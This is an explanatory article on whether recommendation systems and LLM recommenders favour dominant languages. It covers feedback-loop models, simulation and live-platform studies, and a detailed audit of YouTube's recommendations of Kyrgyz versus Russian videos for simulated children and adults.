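The language of a request also affects recommendations, though not always in the direction that its frequency in the training data would suggest. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) asked models for restaurants and products in American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. The wording changed the type of restaurant that every tested model recommended, and larger models were not consistently more or less affected than smaller ones. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) describes similar shifts in university advice. ChatGPT's recommendations about Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, varied with the language of the question. A person who writes in a smaller language might therefore get more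 local suggestions than the language's overall frequency would suggest.

Retrieval is another possible cause in chatbots that search the web before answering. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) treats the language of a question and the user's apparent location as separate influences on which products a search chatbot recommends. It names retrieval as the leading alternative explanation for its result, because such systems find documents less reliably when the question and document are in different languages, and they select English documents disproportionately. The chatbot returned no citations, so the study could not check which documents its answers were based on. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that most other fairness research on these recommenders has used English. It recommends testing in more languages, with validated translations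 and definitions of fairness drawn from the cultures concerned.

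## What happens when a system learns from its own recommendations?

A platform's own recommendations produce much of the data it learns from. The recommender shows some videos, the platform logs how viewers react, and a model retrained on that log chooses what to show next. Researchers call this a feedback loop. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) reports that the model that ranks the YouTube Music app's home page trains continuously on the past four weeks of logged impressions and engagement. Songs that the page showed often last month therefore supply much of the evidence for this month's ranking. The model also learns from the predictions of a larger model trained on YouTube's data, so some of its evidence comes from outside the home page.

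In the invented town, videos in language A start with a lead over videos in language B because more people understand them. A feedback loop can preserve, enlarge or reduce that lead. The outcome depends on how steeply exposure rises with past engagement, and on whether the platform keeps collecting data about videos it ranks low.

### Videos that nobody sees

A video that is never shown gets no clicks, so the platform can't learn how viewers would have reacted to it. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, describes how this affects systems that only exploit what they already know. Users can react only to what they see, training on those reactions reinforces the system's existing picture of them, and much of the catalogue stays undiscovered.

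Suppose the platform has one place on the home page for either of two videos and ranks them with the shrinkage formula, using an average rate of 5% that counts as 100 showings. Among bilingual viewers, the A video has a true watch rate of 8% and 10,000 past showings, which give it an estimate of 7.97%. The B video has a true rate of 10% but only 100 past showings. It needs at least 11 watches to overtake the A video, and in about 58% of cases it gets fewer. In those cases, if the platform always shows the video with the higher estimate, it stops showing the B video, so that video's estimate stays too low indefinitely.

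When a platform overestimates a video's appeal, it shows the video, viewers ignore it and the estimate falls. Underestimates tend to last longer because the platform shows the video less and gathers less evidence to correct them. This most affects videos with little viewing history, which adds to the disadvantage of languages with few speakers.

### Proportional and squared exposure

The Pólya urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows that a feedback loop does not necessarily enlarge a lead. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) describes a version that starts with one black ball and one red ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. If each ball represents a click, the urn models a platform that gives each video exposure in proportion to its past clicks.

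Suppose the A video has 6 clicks, the B video has 4, and viewers are equally likely to click on either when they see it. The next click goes to A with a probability of 60%, so A's expected share after that click is

$$0.6\times\frac{7}{11}+0.4\times\frac{6}{11}=0.6$$

The same calculation works at every later step, so A's expected share stays at 60%. Individual runs drift, but each new click moves the share less than the one before, and every run settles at its own value. Across many runs, these final values have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and in one run out of four A ends with less than half of the clicks. If the videos start with 600 and 400 clicks instead, the standard deviation is only 1.5 points and A almost never loses its lead. Proportional exposure can thus preserve an early advantage indefinitely, even one unrelated to what viewers like.

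Now suppose that each round's exposure is proportional to the square of the last round's share. If A's share is $p$, its next share is

$$p'=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

and 60% becomes 69%, then 84%, then 96%. With square roots instead of squares, 60% falls to 55%, 53% and 51%. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a review of urn models, gives the general result for one user choosing between two items, where exposure depends on accumulated clicks raised to a power $q$. If $q$ is below 1, the shares even out. If $q$ is above 1, one item eventually receives all the clicks. Only at $q=1$ does the share settle at a random value in between.

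That result assumes equal click rates. Franchini also covers unequal rates, where proportional exposure drives the more clickable item's share towards 100%. Across the whole town, the A video's watch rate is 9% and the B video's is 6%. If each starts with half of the exposure, and exposure in each round is proportional to watches in the previous one, A's share rises to 60%, 69%, 77% and 84% over the next four rounds. Among bilingual viewers the two rates are equal, so a separate loop for them would keep the split at 50%. A system that ignores which languages people understand can therefore amplify a gap that would not grow if it took language into account.

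### Limited places and exploration

A home page sorts videos by score and has room for only a limited number, so a slight difference in score can determine whether a video appears. Exposure is therefore rarely proportional to past clicks. If there is room for only one video and the system makes the same predictions for every viewer, a 51% share of past clicks can become 100% of exposure in one step. Personalisation reduces this effect, because a video that ranks too low to be shown to one viewer may be shown to another.

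An item's position on the page adds to the effect. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) ran an online experiment with a vertical list of 20 buttons. They estimated that each button was 1.22 times as likely to receive a click as an equally attractive button directly below it. At that rate, the top button would be about 44 times as likely to receive a click as an equally attractive one at the bottom. If a few extra clicks move an item up several places, its new position can therefore bring it many more.

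Platforms can counteract this by reserving some places for videos they are unsure about, a practice called exploration. Suppose the invented platform splits 20% of showings evenly between the two videos and divides the rest by the squared rule. A's share then rises from 60% to about 89% and stops there. To bring it back to 50%, the platform would have to split more than half of all showings evenly. In a live test on one of the largest short-video platforms, Su and colleagues ran a programme that reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. About 50% more videos than in the control group received at least 10,000 positive reactions within three months of leaving the programme, which suggests that the usual system had been missing many videos people would have liked.

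### Eight histories of the same songs

In an urn, identical starting points can lead to different winners. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether the same happens with people and music. They built a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw no information about other visitors. The researchers randomly assigned the rest, about 5,700, to eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

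The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second listed them in one column, ordered by downloads in the eight worlds and at random for people who saw no download counts. Altogether, 14,341 people took part.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose without seeing the counts. Salganik and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all songs have equal shares to 1 when a single song has all the downloads. The results were also less predictable. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group that saw no counts. Songs popular in that group rarely did badly in the worlds, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the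 second experiment.

The site assigned people at random within each experiment, which makes those comparisons strong. Comparing one experiment with the other is less reliable because the site recruited people differently and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%, though Salganik and colleagues did not think this had much effect. Half of the participants listened to no more than one song, and about 80% lived in the United States. The sorted list in the second experiment was the simplest kind of feedback loop, with no personalisation and no model to retrain. Every song started from zero, so the experiment did not test what happens when some songs begin with an advantage.

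*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, did give some songs an advantage by inverting the songs' true popularity, so that participants saw false information about which ones were successful. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A video maker whose view count includes a large foreign audience might benefit at home in a similar way, but that count would be genuine, and the experiment did not test this case.

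### A majority and a minority in one loop

Personalised recommenders are harder to rerun with real people, so many researchers simulate the loop instead. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) starts with MovieLens-1M, a dataset of 1,000,209 ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. It compares three algorithms: one that finds users with similar ratings, one that uses Bayesian Personalized Ranking, and one that recommends to each user the most popular films they have not yet rated.

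Each simulation ran for 20 rounds. In every round, the algorithm trained on 80% of the ratings and produced a list of films for each user. The simulated user then picked a film with a probability that fell exponentially down the list. The simulation generated a rating from the user's and the film's average ratings, plus random noise, and added it to the data for the next round.

With all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, most steeply with Bayesian Personalized Ranking. That algorithm also showed the clearest fall in the proportion of films that appeared in at least one person's list. Mansoury and colleagues explained the rise with a short calculation. If a round adds $K$ ratings to a data set of $|D_t|$ ratings, the average popularity of the films in the data changes from $\bar P_t$ to

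$$\bar P_{t+1}=\bar P_t+\frac{K\theta_t}{|D_t|+K}$$

where $\theta_t$ is how much more popular the recommended films are than those already in the data. If they have 100 more ratings on average and the new choices make up 1% of the enlarged data, the average rises by 1. The formula produces amplification only when $\theta_t$ is positive. A recommender that favoured less popular films would lower the average in the same way.

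Women were the minority in this study, making up 28% of users and giving 25% of the ratings. Over the rounds, the recorded genre preferences of men and women became much more alike, mainly because women's profiles moved towards the starting average, which men's ratings had largely determined. Men's profiles moved slightly away from it. Individual women's profiles also ended up further from their own starting points than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues plotted these results as curves and did not state effect sizes in the text.

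The finding suggests how a feedback loop might affect speakers of a smaller language whose viewing makes up a minority of the data. But the difference may not come entirely from the recommender's bias towards majority tastes. Women had rated 144 films each on average and men 174, so each added film changed the average woman's profile more. The simulation also changed only the records, not anyone's taste. A woman whose profile filled with action films might still have preferred dramas, but the system would have been less able to detect that.

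### When the smaller class gains

Popularity ranking can also help a small group of items, which Germano and colleagues called the few-get-richer effect. They studied lists sorted by clicks that contain two recognisable classes of item, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources. Some people prefer one class, some prefer the other, and the rest click mostly according to position. If one class has only a few items, its supporters all click on the same few, which rise to the top and then also get clicks from people with no preference.

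They tested it with 786 people, who each chose one of 20 pictures of cats and dogs. The dog pictures started at the bottom of the list. For some groups the order stayed fixed, and for others the most clicked pictures moved up. The table gives the dog pictures' combined share of clicks. Its last column comes from a simulation of the popularity ranking, which was based on behaviour in the experiment and gave every group the same mix of dog and cat lovers.

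| Dog pictures in the list | Fixed order | Sorted by popularity | Simulated, same mix of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% | 47% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% | 75% |

Three dog pictures attracted far fewer clicks than 17 did when the order was fixed, but more when the pictures were ranked by popularity. Clicks peaked at eight dog pictures, probably by chance, since that group included more dog lovers.

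The proof of this effect relies on narrow conditions. People must favour higher positions, so that an item gets $\beta$ times as many clicks as an equally attractive one just below it, with $\beta$ above 1. The small class must contain fewer than $M/(1+\beta)$ of the $M$ items, which means at most 9 of 20 when $\beta=1.22$. Both classes must have the same number of committed supporters, and most people must have no preference. In simulations, the effect persisted under weaker conditions, including one case where seven times as many people preferred the larger class as the smaller one.

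For a small language to benefit, each of its videos needs many supporters. Suppose the town's platform offers three B videos and 17 A videos. The town has 600 people who understand B, or 200 per B video, and 900 who understand A, or about 53 per A video. The B videos could rise to the top and then attract bilingual viewers. But if the ranking also counts the 10,000 A speakers abroad, there are about 641 people per A video, and A has the advantage. In the cat and dog experiment, the class that started at the bottom also had more supporters, 55% of participants against 30%. A language with few videos and few speakers would not have that support.

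### Evidence from live platforms

Researchers outside a company can rarely observe a full loop, from a change in exposure to the recommendations that follow. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that comes close to showing one. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign of clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the clips' scores for a random tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

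Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5% of the first group received at least one clip, against 2.3% of the control group. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing, but viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% that week. Eight weeks after the campaign, it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

The mix of recommended videos changed too. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up about 4.07% of the treated group's recommendations, compared with 3.92% of the control group's, a relative increase of 3.9%. The share for books was 2.4% lower in relative terms. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often been recommended to people who liked celebrity videos before the experiment.

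Luo and colleagues concluded that the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so their ordinary behaviour gave it too little evidence to correct the estimate, which they called an "inaction zone". One additional clip provided enough evidence. Alternatively, the clips may have worked as advertising and created a new interest, and the recommender then responded to it. Treated users also watched a larger share of the videos they received, which could fit either explanation. Under both, a brief change in exposure altered behaviour and recommendations for weeks. The celebrities had between 100,000 and more than 10 million followers, so the experiment does not show that an unknown video maker would benefit equally.

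*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a live test on a news site in which a learning system reduced popularity bias, the concentration on popular items, among readers with personalised recommendations compared with a control group. Two daily measures of the bias fell by over 49% and over 44%, and a third by over 4%. The bias was highest among the least active readers, who give a site the fewest clicks to learn from. The test covered a short period, so the effect could change as the system keeps learning from its own recommendations.

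### What simulations assume about users

Simulations can follow a feedback loop for years, but researchers have to decide how the simulated users behave. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier work for relying on ratings instead of clicks or purchases, never retraining the recommender and testing only a few algorithms. They simulated two years of recommendations from eight recommenders, with monthly retraining, using Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm music listening records from 366 people. They also varied how often the simulated users followed recommendations, from never to always.

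In the Amazon data, more reliance on recommendations generally concentrated purchases on fewer products. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient at the end of the two years was 0.71 if nobody followed its recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. In the Last.fm data, the differences were small, and a method that suggests items similar to those a user already knows spread listening more widely than the other methods. In both data sets, concentration grew more slowly over time.

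Each simulated user's own choices also became less varied over time, at every level of reliance on recommendations. Part of this decline must therefore come from the rule for choices users make without the recommender, which also favours popular and familiar items. Under that rule, 40% of the items a user considers are the most popular ones overall, 40% are items the user has often chosen before, and 20% are random unfamiliar ones.

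In *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2020), Chong and Abeliuk used recorded reactions instead of invented ones. They took ratings of 100 jokes from the website Jester, started with 500 users and added about 4,000 more. They trained one version of each recommender once and retrained the other after every 100 recommendations. The most unequal results came from a retrained system that picked jokes in proportion to the square of their average rating. This differs from squaring a joke's share of exposure, because showing a joke more often does not by itself raise its average rating. In the Jester data, the number of ratings a joke received had no correlation with its average rating.

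Other recent simulations use more realistic-looking data or users. *Stay or Stray* (2026) applies a mathematical model of the loop to about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform, and popularity bias emerged over 100,000 simulated steps. The logs are real, but the listeners are simulated using statistical distributions fitted to groups of users. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), AI agents act as shoppers. The simulation gave a packet of make-up remover wipes slightly more exposure in the first two rounds, and its lead in likes kept growing after the boost ended. The test followed only one product, and real shoppers may react differently from the agents.

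Simulated users also have fewer options than real ones. In the film simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, users could not search for a film, ask a friend or leave the service, and a film's position on the list determined how likely they were to choose it, whatever their taste. A real Tamil speaker who gets a page of English videos can search in Tamil or open another app, which would weaken the loop, or watch the English videos instead, which would strengthen it. Neither that simulation nor the one by Barlacchi and colleagues modelled which languages users understood, though other researchers have simulated how a loop affects the balance between local and US music.

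## Do video recommendations favour dominant languages?

Unlike simulations that leave out language, an audit of a live platform can show how it treats people who understand two languages. Researchers record what the platform recommends under controlled conditions. The most detailed audit of a smaller language took place in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia where Russian is an official language alongside Kyrgyz. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) found that YouTube showed new visitors about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones. Simulated adults who watched Kyrgyz videos kept getting more of them, but simulated children who watched Kyrgyz cartoons got fewer as they browsed.

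### Children's viewing in Bishkek

The audit followed fieldwork in the capital, Bishkek, where members of the team spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families, who had 46 children aged nine months to 16 years. Adults often mixed Kyrgyz and Russian, but many of the children spoke only Russian, even when addressed in Kyrgyz. Parents said their children spent at least two to three hours a day with online media, and often blamed YouTube for the children's preference for Russian.

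Of the 74 videos that the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian, one was in English and three had only instrumental music. The children also sang and quoted lines from their favourite Russian videos. One family had blocked popular Russian video makers, hoping that YouTube would suggest more in Kyrgyz, but reported that the children then watched almost everything in English.

These families came to the study through personal contacts, so they may not be typical. YouTube was also not the only source of Russian in their children's lives. *Raising Little Russians* (McDermott, 2019), an earlier study of one Kyrgyz family in Bishkek, described Russian as the city's common language. Escher and colleagues cite it when noting that parents in some middle-class homes speak to their children mostly in Russian. Schools are another source. According to education ministry figures in *Балдар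 орусча сүйлөп, эне тилин унута баштады*, an article from Azattyk, the Kyrgyz service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 60% of one intake of about 147,000 first-graders entered Kyrgyz-language classes and 40% entered Russian-language ones. The article also reports that demand for Russian-language schools remains strong in Bishkek and other large cities.

Russian made up about 95% of the viewing the researchers saw, compared with 40% of school places nationwide. The gap could come from YouTube's recommendations, the children's own preferences, or both. To separate the two, the researchers needed to know what YouTube would recommend to a child who had chosen Kyrgyz.

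### Simulated viewers and hand-labelled videos

Escher and colleagues used a sock-puppet audit, in which automated browsers imitate users and record what the platform shows them. They ran Firefox on computers in Kyrgyzstan, connected to public networks, with Kyrgyz set as the preferred language. Each simulated user started with a clean browser and took part only once, so that one run's history couldn't affect the next. The simulated users did not sign in.

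The browsers recorded 26,016 recommendations of 10,741 different videos. The team found no publicly available software that could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, and titles did not reliably show a video's language, partly because YouTube had translated the titles of popular English videos into Russian. Students at a university in Bishkek therefore labelled the languages of all the videos by hand. Two students judged each video separately, and a third settled disagreements. A video could have several language labels or none. Agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the disputed videos that the team reviewed were borderline cases, such as a *Tom and Jerry* cartoon with an English title card but no speech.

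The audit reports its results as odds ratios. If a fraction $p_1$ of recommendations has one label and a fraction $p_2$ has another, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

A value of 1 means no difference. If 33% of recommendations were in Russian and 30% in Kyrgyz, for example, the ratio would be 1.15. The table gives the main results.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
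|---|---|---|
| Home page in Bishkek: Russian against Kyrgyz | 1.00 | 0.86–1.15 |
| Home page in Kochkor: Russian against Kyrgyz | 1.15 | 1.00–1.32 |
| Searches spelled alike in both languages: Russian against Kyrgyz | 4.81 | 3.53–6.56 |
| Russian results: child searches against adult searches | 1.51 | 1.37–1.68 |
| English results: child searches against adult searches | 1.27 | 1.04–1.54 |
| Kyrgyz results: child searches against adult searches | 0.12 | 0.07–0.20 |
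| Kyrgyz child persona, last step: English against Kyrgyz | 1.75 | 1.14–2.69 |
| Kyrgyz child persona, last step: wordless against Kyrgyz | 1.60 | 1.04–2.47 |
| Kyrgyz child persona, Kyrgyz videos: last step against first | 0.33 | 0.21–0.53 |

### New users in a city and a village

In the first experiment, 232 browsers in Bishkek and 232 in the village of Kochkor opened YouTube's home page and recorded the top six videos. In Bishkek, 66% of residents are ethnically Kyrgyz and 23% are native Russian speakers, according to the 2009 census. In the region around Kochkor, the figures are 99.2% and 0.06%. If YouTube's recommendations had matched local language use, the videos on Kochkor's home pages would have been mostly in Kyrgyz.

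Bishkek and Kochkor got similar pages, with no significant difference between the two places in the share of Russian or Kyrgyz videos. In Bishkek, the two languages were equally common, and both were well ahead of English, with odds 1.91 times as high. In Kochkor, Russian was slightly ahead of Kyrgyz, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

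Whether this is a skew depends on the baseline. Russian was heavily over-represented compared with its share of native speakers in Kochkor. But the census figure does not count people who understand Russian as a second language, so the mismatch between the languages recommended and those villagers understood was probably smaller. Kyrgyz was almost certainly over-represented compared with its share of YouTube's catalogue, because far more people make videos in Russian or English. YouTube may have treated Kyrgyzstan as a single market and shown new users what was popular across the country. That would explain why the pages were alike, but the experiment did not test it.

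### What children and adults search for

Children in the fieldwork often found videos by searching, so the second experiment tested search results. In May 2023, Escher and colleagues collected popular YouTube searches in Kyrgyzstan from Google Trends, a public record of search activity. They kept 59 terms that appeared only in Google's category for children's interests and 85 that appeared only in the general list. The fieldwork confirmed that children had used 35 of the 59. The team then used a browser in Bishkek to search for each term in its original form, in Russian, and in Kyrgyz, and recorded the first ten results for each of the 432 searches.

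In their original form, the children's search terms mostly brought up Russian videos, partly because 71% of the terms were in Russian, compared with 31% of the adults' terms. When translations evened out the number of Russian and Kyrgyz searches, the children's terms still returned more Russian videos and far fewer Kyrgyz ones than the adults' terms. The odds ratio for Kyrgyz results was 0.12, so if 30% of the results for adults' terms were in Kyrgyz, only about 5% of those for children's terms would be.

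The search topics may account for part of this difference. At least six of the adult terms specify Kyrgyz material, such as "songs in Kyrgyz" and "Kyrgyz film", even after translation into Russian. None of the children's terms do, and some specify Russian material, including "Russian fairy tales" and cartoons such as *Masha and the Bear*. A search engine that favoured neither language could therefore return more Kyrgyz videos for the adult list. But six terms out of 85 are probably too few to explain the whole gap, and the result still describes what children in Kyrgyzstan are likely to see when they search for what interests them.

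YouTube responded to the language of a search when the spelling made it clear. The 92 terms that differed between the languages returned mostly Russian videos when entered in Russian and mostly Kyrgyz videos when entered in Kyrgyz. The other 52 terms, including "TikTok", "Harry Potter" and "Minecraft" in Cyrillic, are spelled the same in both languages. For these, the odds of a Russian result were 4.81 times the odds of a Kyrgyz one. For example, if 15% of the results were in Kyrgyz, about 46% would be in Russian.

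YouTube may still have given people what they wanted. Someone in Bishkek who types "Harry Potter" may be looking for a Russian video, a Kyrgyz one or either, and Escher and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which from the search. The list also includes Baba Yaga, a witch from Slavic folk tales, and the Soviet song "Katyusha", for which Russian results would be unsurprising. But it contains several Kyrgyz personal names too. The browser was set to Kyrgyz throughout, which was evidently not enough to shift the results of ambiguous searches towards Kyrgyz.

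Typing habits can cause Kyrgyz searches to return more Russian videos. Kyrgyz has three letters that Russian lacks (ң, ө and ү), and typing them on a phone means holding down another key. Many people use the nearest Russian letters instead, so "көк" (blue) becomes "кок". In a test of 25 terms, the first ten results contained an average of 1.12 more Russian videos and 1.00 fewer Kyrgyz videos when the terms were typed this way. The paper lists effect sizes of 2.18 and −2.5, but those numbers match the t-statistics, which also depend on sample size. The confidence intervals imply effect sizes of about 0.4 and −0.5, which are moderate.

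### Browsing after ten Kyrgyz videos

The third experiment tested whether YouTube adapts to a child who clearly prefers Kyrgyz. Escher and colleagues created four personas: a child and an adult who watched Kyrgyz videos, and a child and an adult who watched Russian ones. Each persona had a list of ten videos, taken from the top results in its language for child or adult search terms. A simulated user watched all ten in random order, each for about five minutes or to the end if it was shorter. The user then browsed for eight steps, each time choosing a recommendation or returning to the home page, while the program recorded the top six recommendations. The analysis covers 41 to 47 runs of each persona.

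Russian child personas got mostly Russian recommendations at all eight steps, and Kyrgyz adult personas got mostly Kyrgyz ones. YouTube could therefore detect an interest in Kyrgyz and had enough videos to serve it. Kyrgyz child personas also got more Kyrgyz videos than any other kind at the first step, but by the eighth, English videos and videos without words were each more common. The odds of a Kyrgyz recommendation had fallen to a third of their initial level. If, for example, 40% of recommendations had been in Kyrgyz at the start, about 18% would have been at the end.

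Escher and colleagues concluded that children encounter more Russian than Kyrgyz content even after signalling a strong preference for Kyrgyz. Their browsing results support a narrower claim, because the differences they report for the last step concern English and wordless videos, not Russian ones. They also wrote that the child personas got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users did. This compares eight steps of browsing with a single view of the home page, and it does not hold for every step, because the child personas at first got clearly more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language.

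The simulated children's random choices may have contributed to the decline. A real child who wanted Kyrgyz would keep choosing Kyrgyz videos, and the recommender would keep receiving evidence of that preference. The programs chose without regard to language, so each English or wordless video they opened made their viewing history more mixed. The adult personas browsed in the same way without losing their Kyrgyz recommendations, so random choices alone can't explain the difference. But they could have enlarged it, since a program choosing at random is more likely to open a non-Kyrgyz video when the first page is mixed.

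YouTube may also have treated the ten children's videos mainly as evidence of an interest in cartoons. Many cartoons exist in several languages and some have no words, so an interest in them is weaker evidence of a language preference than an interest in Kyrgyz films or songs. A toddler may enjoy a wordless cartoon as much as a Kyrgyz one, but parents who want their children to hear Kyrgyz are still worse off.

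### Sharing a device with an adult

Many families in the fieldwork shared phones and smart televisions. To imitate this, the researchers had a simulated user watch ten adult videos, wait five minutes, then watch ten children's videos and browse for eight steps. They compared these shared devices with devices that only a child had used.

When the adult had watched Kyrgyz videos, the child got more Kyrgyz recommendations at every step, even if the child's own ten videos were in Russian. A Kyrgyz child who shared a device with a Kyrgyz adult was recommended more Kyrgyz videos than English or Russian ones at every step. The decline between the first and last steps was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.063), although a smaller decline is still quite possible.

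The shared device had a history of 20 Kyrgyz videos, compared with ten on the child's own device, so the longer history could explain part of the benefit. The type of video seems to matter more, since ten videos on subjects that adults search for were enough to keep Kyrgyz recommendations coming in the earlier experiment. Many of the 20 videos that YouTube recommended most often on the shared Kyrgyz devices were films, which both children and adults search for. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether a young child would choose these films over cartoons.

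### The supply of Kyrgyz children's videos

A shortage of Kyrgyz videos for children could have produced the same results, so Escher and colleagues measured how much was available. Two channels, the state-sponsored Balastan and UNICEF Kyrgyzstan, had together posted more than 1,300 hours, enough for a child to watch an hour a day for over three and a half years. Those two channels supplied only 20% of the Kyrgyz children's videos that the audit collected. D Billions, a Bishkek group that makes children's videos and had one of the most viewed channels on YouTube, also runs a Kyrgyz channel with over 600 videos.

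This rules out the possibility that YouTube ran out of Kyrgyz cartoons after a few recommendations, but it does not show that the choice was equal across languages. There are far more children's videos in Russian and English, so a system looking for the best match to a particular cartoon would find more candidates in those languages. Some of the 1,300 hours may also hold children's attention less well than the most popular Russian shows, and the audit had no way to compare them.

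The students also recorded the apparent ethnicity of people in the videos. Only 2.7% of 4,424 Russian-language videos featured someone they judged to be ethnically Kyrgyz. Of 1,378 videos featuring ethnically Kyrgyz people, 90.3% included Kyrgyz speech or text and 8.6% included Russian. So a child in Kyrgyzstan who gets Russian recommendations is usually watching people or characters from elsewhere, not Kyrgyz video makers who have switched to Russian to reach more viewers.

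### Limits of the Kyrgyz audit

The searches date from May 2023, and YouTube has since deployed new methods of candidate generation. The simulated viewers used a desktop browser without accounts, while the families in the fieldwork watched on phones, tablets and televisions. If a child uses a parent's account, it may hold years of viewing history, compared with ten or 20 videos in the audit. YouTube Kids, a separate service for children, did not support Kyrgyzstan.

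The audit's confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the published regression formulas include no term for the individual run or video. Six recommendations from one page are likely to resemble one another, as are pages opened at the same time from the same network. Wider intervals would matter little for an odds ratio of 4.81 but could affect the results for the last browsing step, where the lower ends of the intervals are close to 1.

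The findings may not apply to other countries. Escher and colleagues tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. In Algeria, where they had expected YouTube to favour French as it had favoured Russian, it most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They concluded that they couldn't interpret this result without knowing more about how Algerians use YouTube and what worries them. Taken at face value, it is evidence against a general rule that YouTube favours the language of a former colonial power. It also suggests that a platform's dominant language may not be the one researchers would expect from a country's history.

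The audit shows what YouTube recommended, but not why. Escher and colleagues named the supply of videos in each language and popularity metrics as possible causes without testing either. YouTube did not respond to requests for comment from the magazine that published WIRED's *This Indigenous Language Survived Russian Occupation. Can It Survive YouTube?*

Audits of TikTok are another reason to be cautious about any single result. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) reports a sock-puppet audit in which a user's location affected recommendations more than the language setting did. Following accounts had a stronger effect than how long the simulated users watched or which posts they liked. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) also found a strong effect of location, but its main conclusion is that such findings are hard to reproduce and may hold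 only for a short time. The Kyrgyzstan audit used the same language setting in every browser, so it can't show whether changing the setting would have helped. As far as the published audit shows, nobody has reported repeating its experiments on YouTube's current system.

### Views in four large languages

If recommendations favour a large language, the benefit might reach most of its videos or only a few. Ordinary searches can't show which, because they mainly return popular videos. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) drew a random sample of YouTube videos for *One Platform, Four Languages*. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier. When someone searches for the first few characters of an identifier in a particular format, YouTube returns up to 20 videos whose identifiers start with those characters, followed by a dash. The researchers repeated this search with random characters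 between September 2023 and March 2024 and collected 246,381 videos.

They identified the spoken language with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, which gives a confidence score for each video. Speakers of each language checked 90 videos to set the minimum score. The table covers the videos that met that minimum.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in the sample | 33,772 | 10,446 | 17,142 | 7,031 |
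| Median views | 38 | 39 | 37 | 34 |
| Mean views | 7,644 | 10,883 | 10,763 | 10,432 |
| Videos with over 10,000 views | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Share of views held by the top 0.1% | 54.1% | 53.7% | 78.6% | 58.7% |
| Share of views held by the top 1% | 84.9% | 86.5% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| Share of views held by the top 10% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The typical video had between 34 and 39 views in all four languages. English has more potential viewers than Russian, but an ordinary English video did no better than an ordinary Russian one, presumably because it also competes with more videos. In each language, the top 1% of videos held at least 84.9% of the views, so a larger audience mainly benefits a small number of hits. If viewing in Kyrgyzstan follows the same pattern, a Kyrgyz cartoon competes mainly with a few famous Russian series rather than with the millions of Russian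 videos that almost nobody watches.

Views were most concentrated in Hindi of the four languages, although it had the smallest proportion of videos with over 10,000 views. More than half of the Hindi videos in the 2024 samples dated from 2023, compared with about a quarter of the English ones, so many had had little time to gather views. Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical videos, made up 58% of the Hindi sample and between 25% and 31% of the others. McGrady and colleagues linked both patterns to India's 2020 ban on TikTok, which probably sent many makers of short videos to YouTube. The distribution of views can therefore differ between languages for reasons that have little to do with how the recommender treats them.

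The figures for the most popular videos are also uncertain, even though the samples are large. The top 0.1% of the Russian sample is only seven videos, which received 58.7% of the sample's views. The whole sample had about 73 million views, so one more video with 30 million would have raised the average by about 40%. The language check also removed 64% of the videos that Whisper had identified as English, but only 14% of those identified as Spanish. It probably removed many music videos, because sung words are harder for the software to recognise, and these may include some of the most popular videos.

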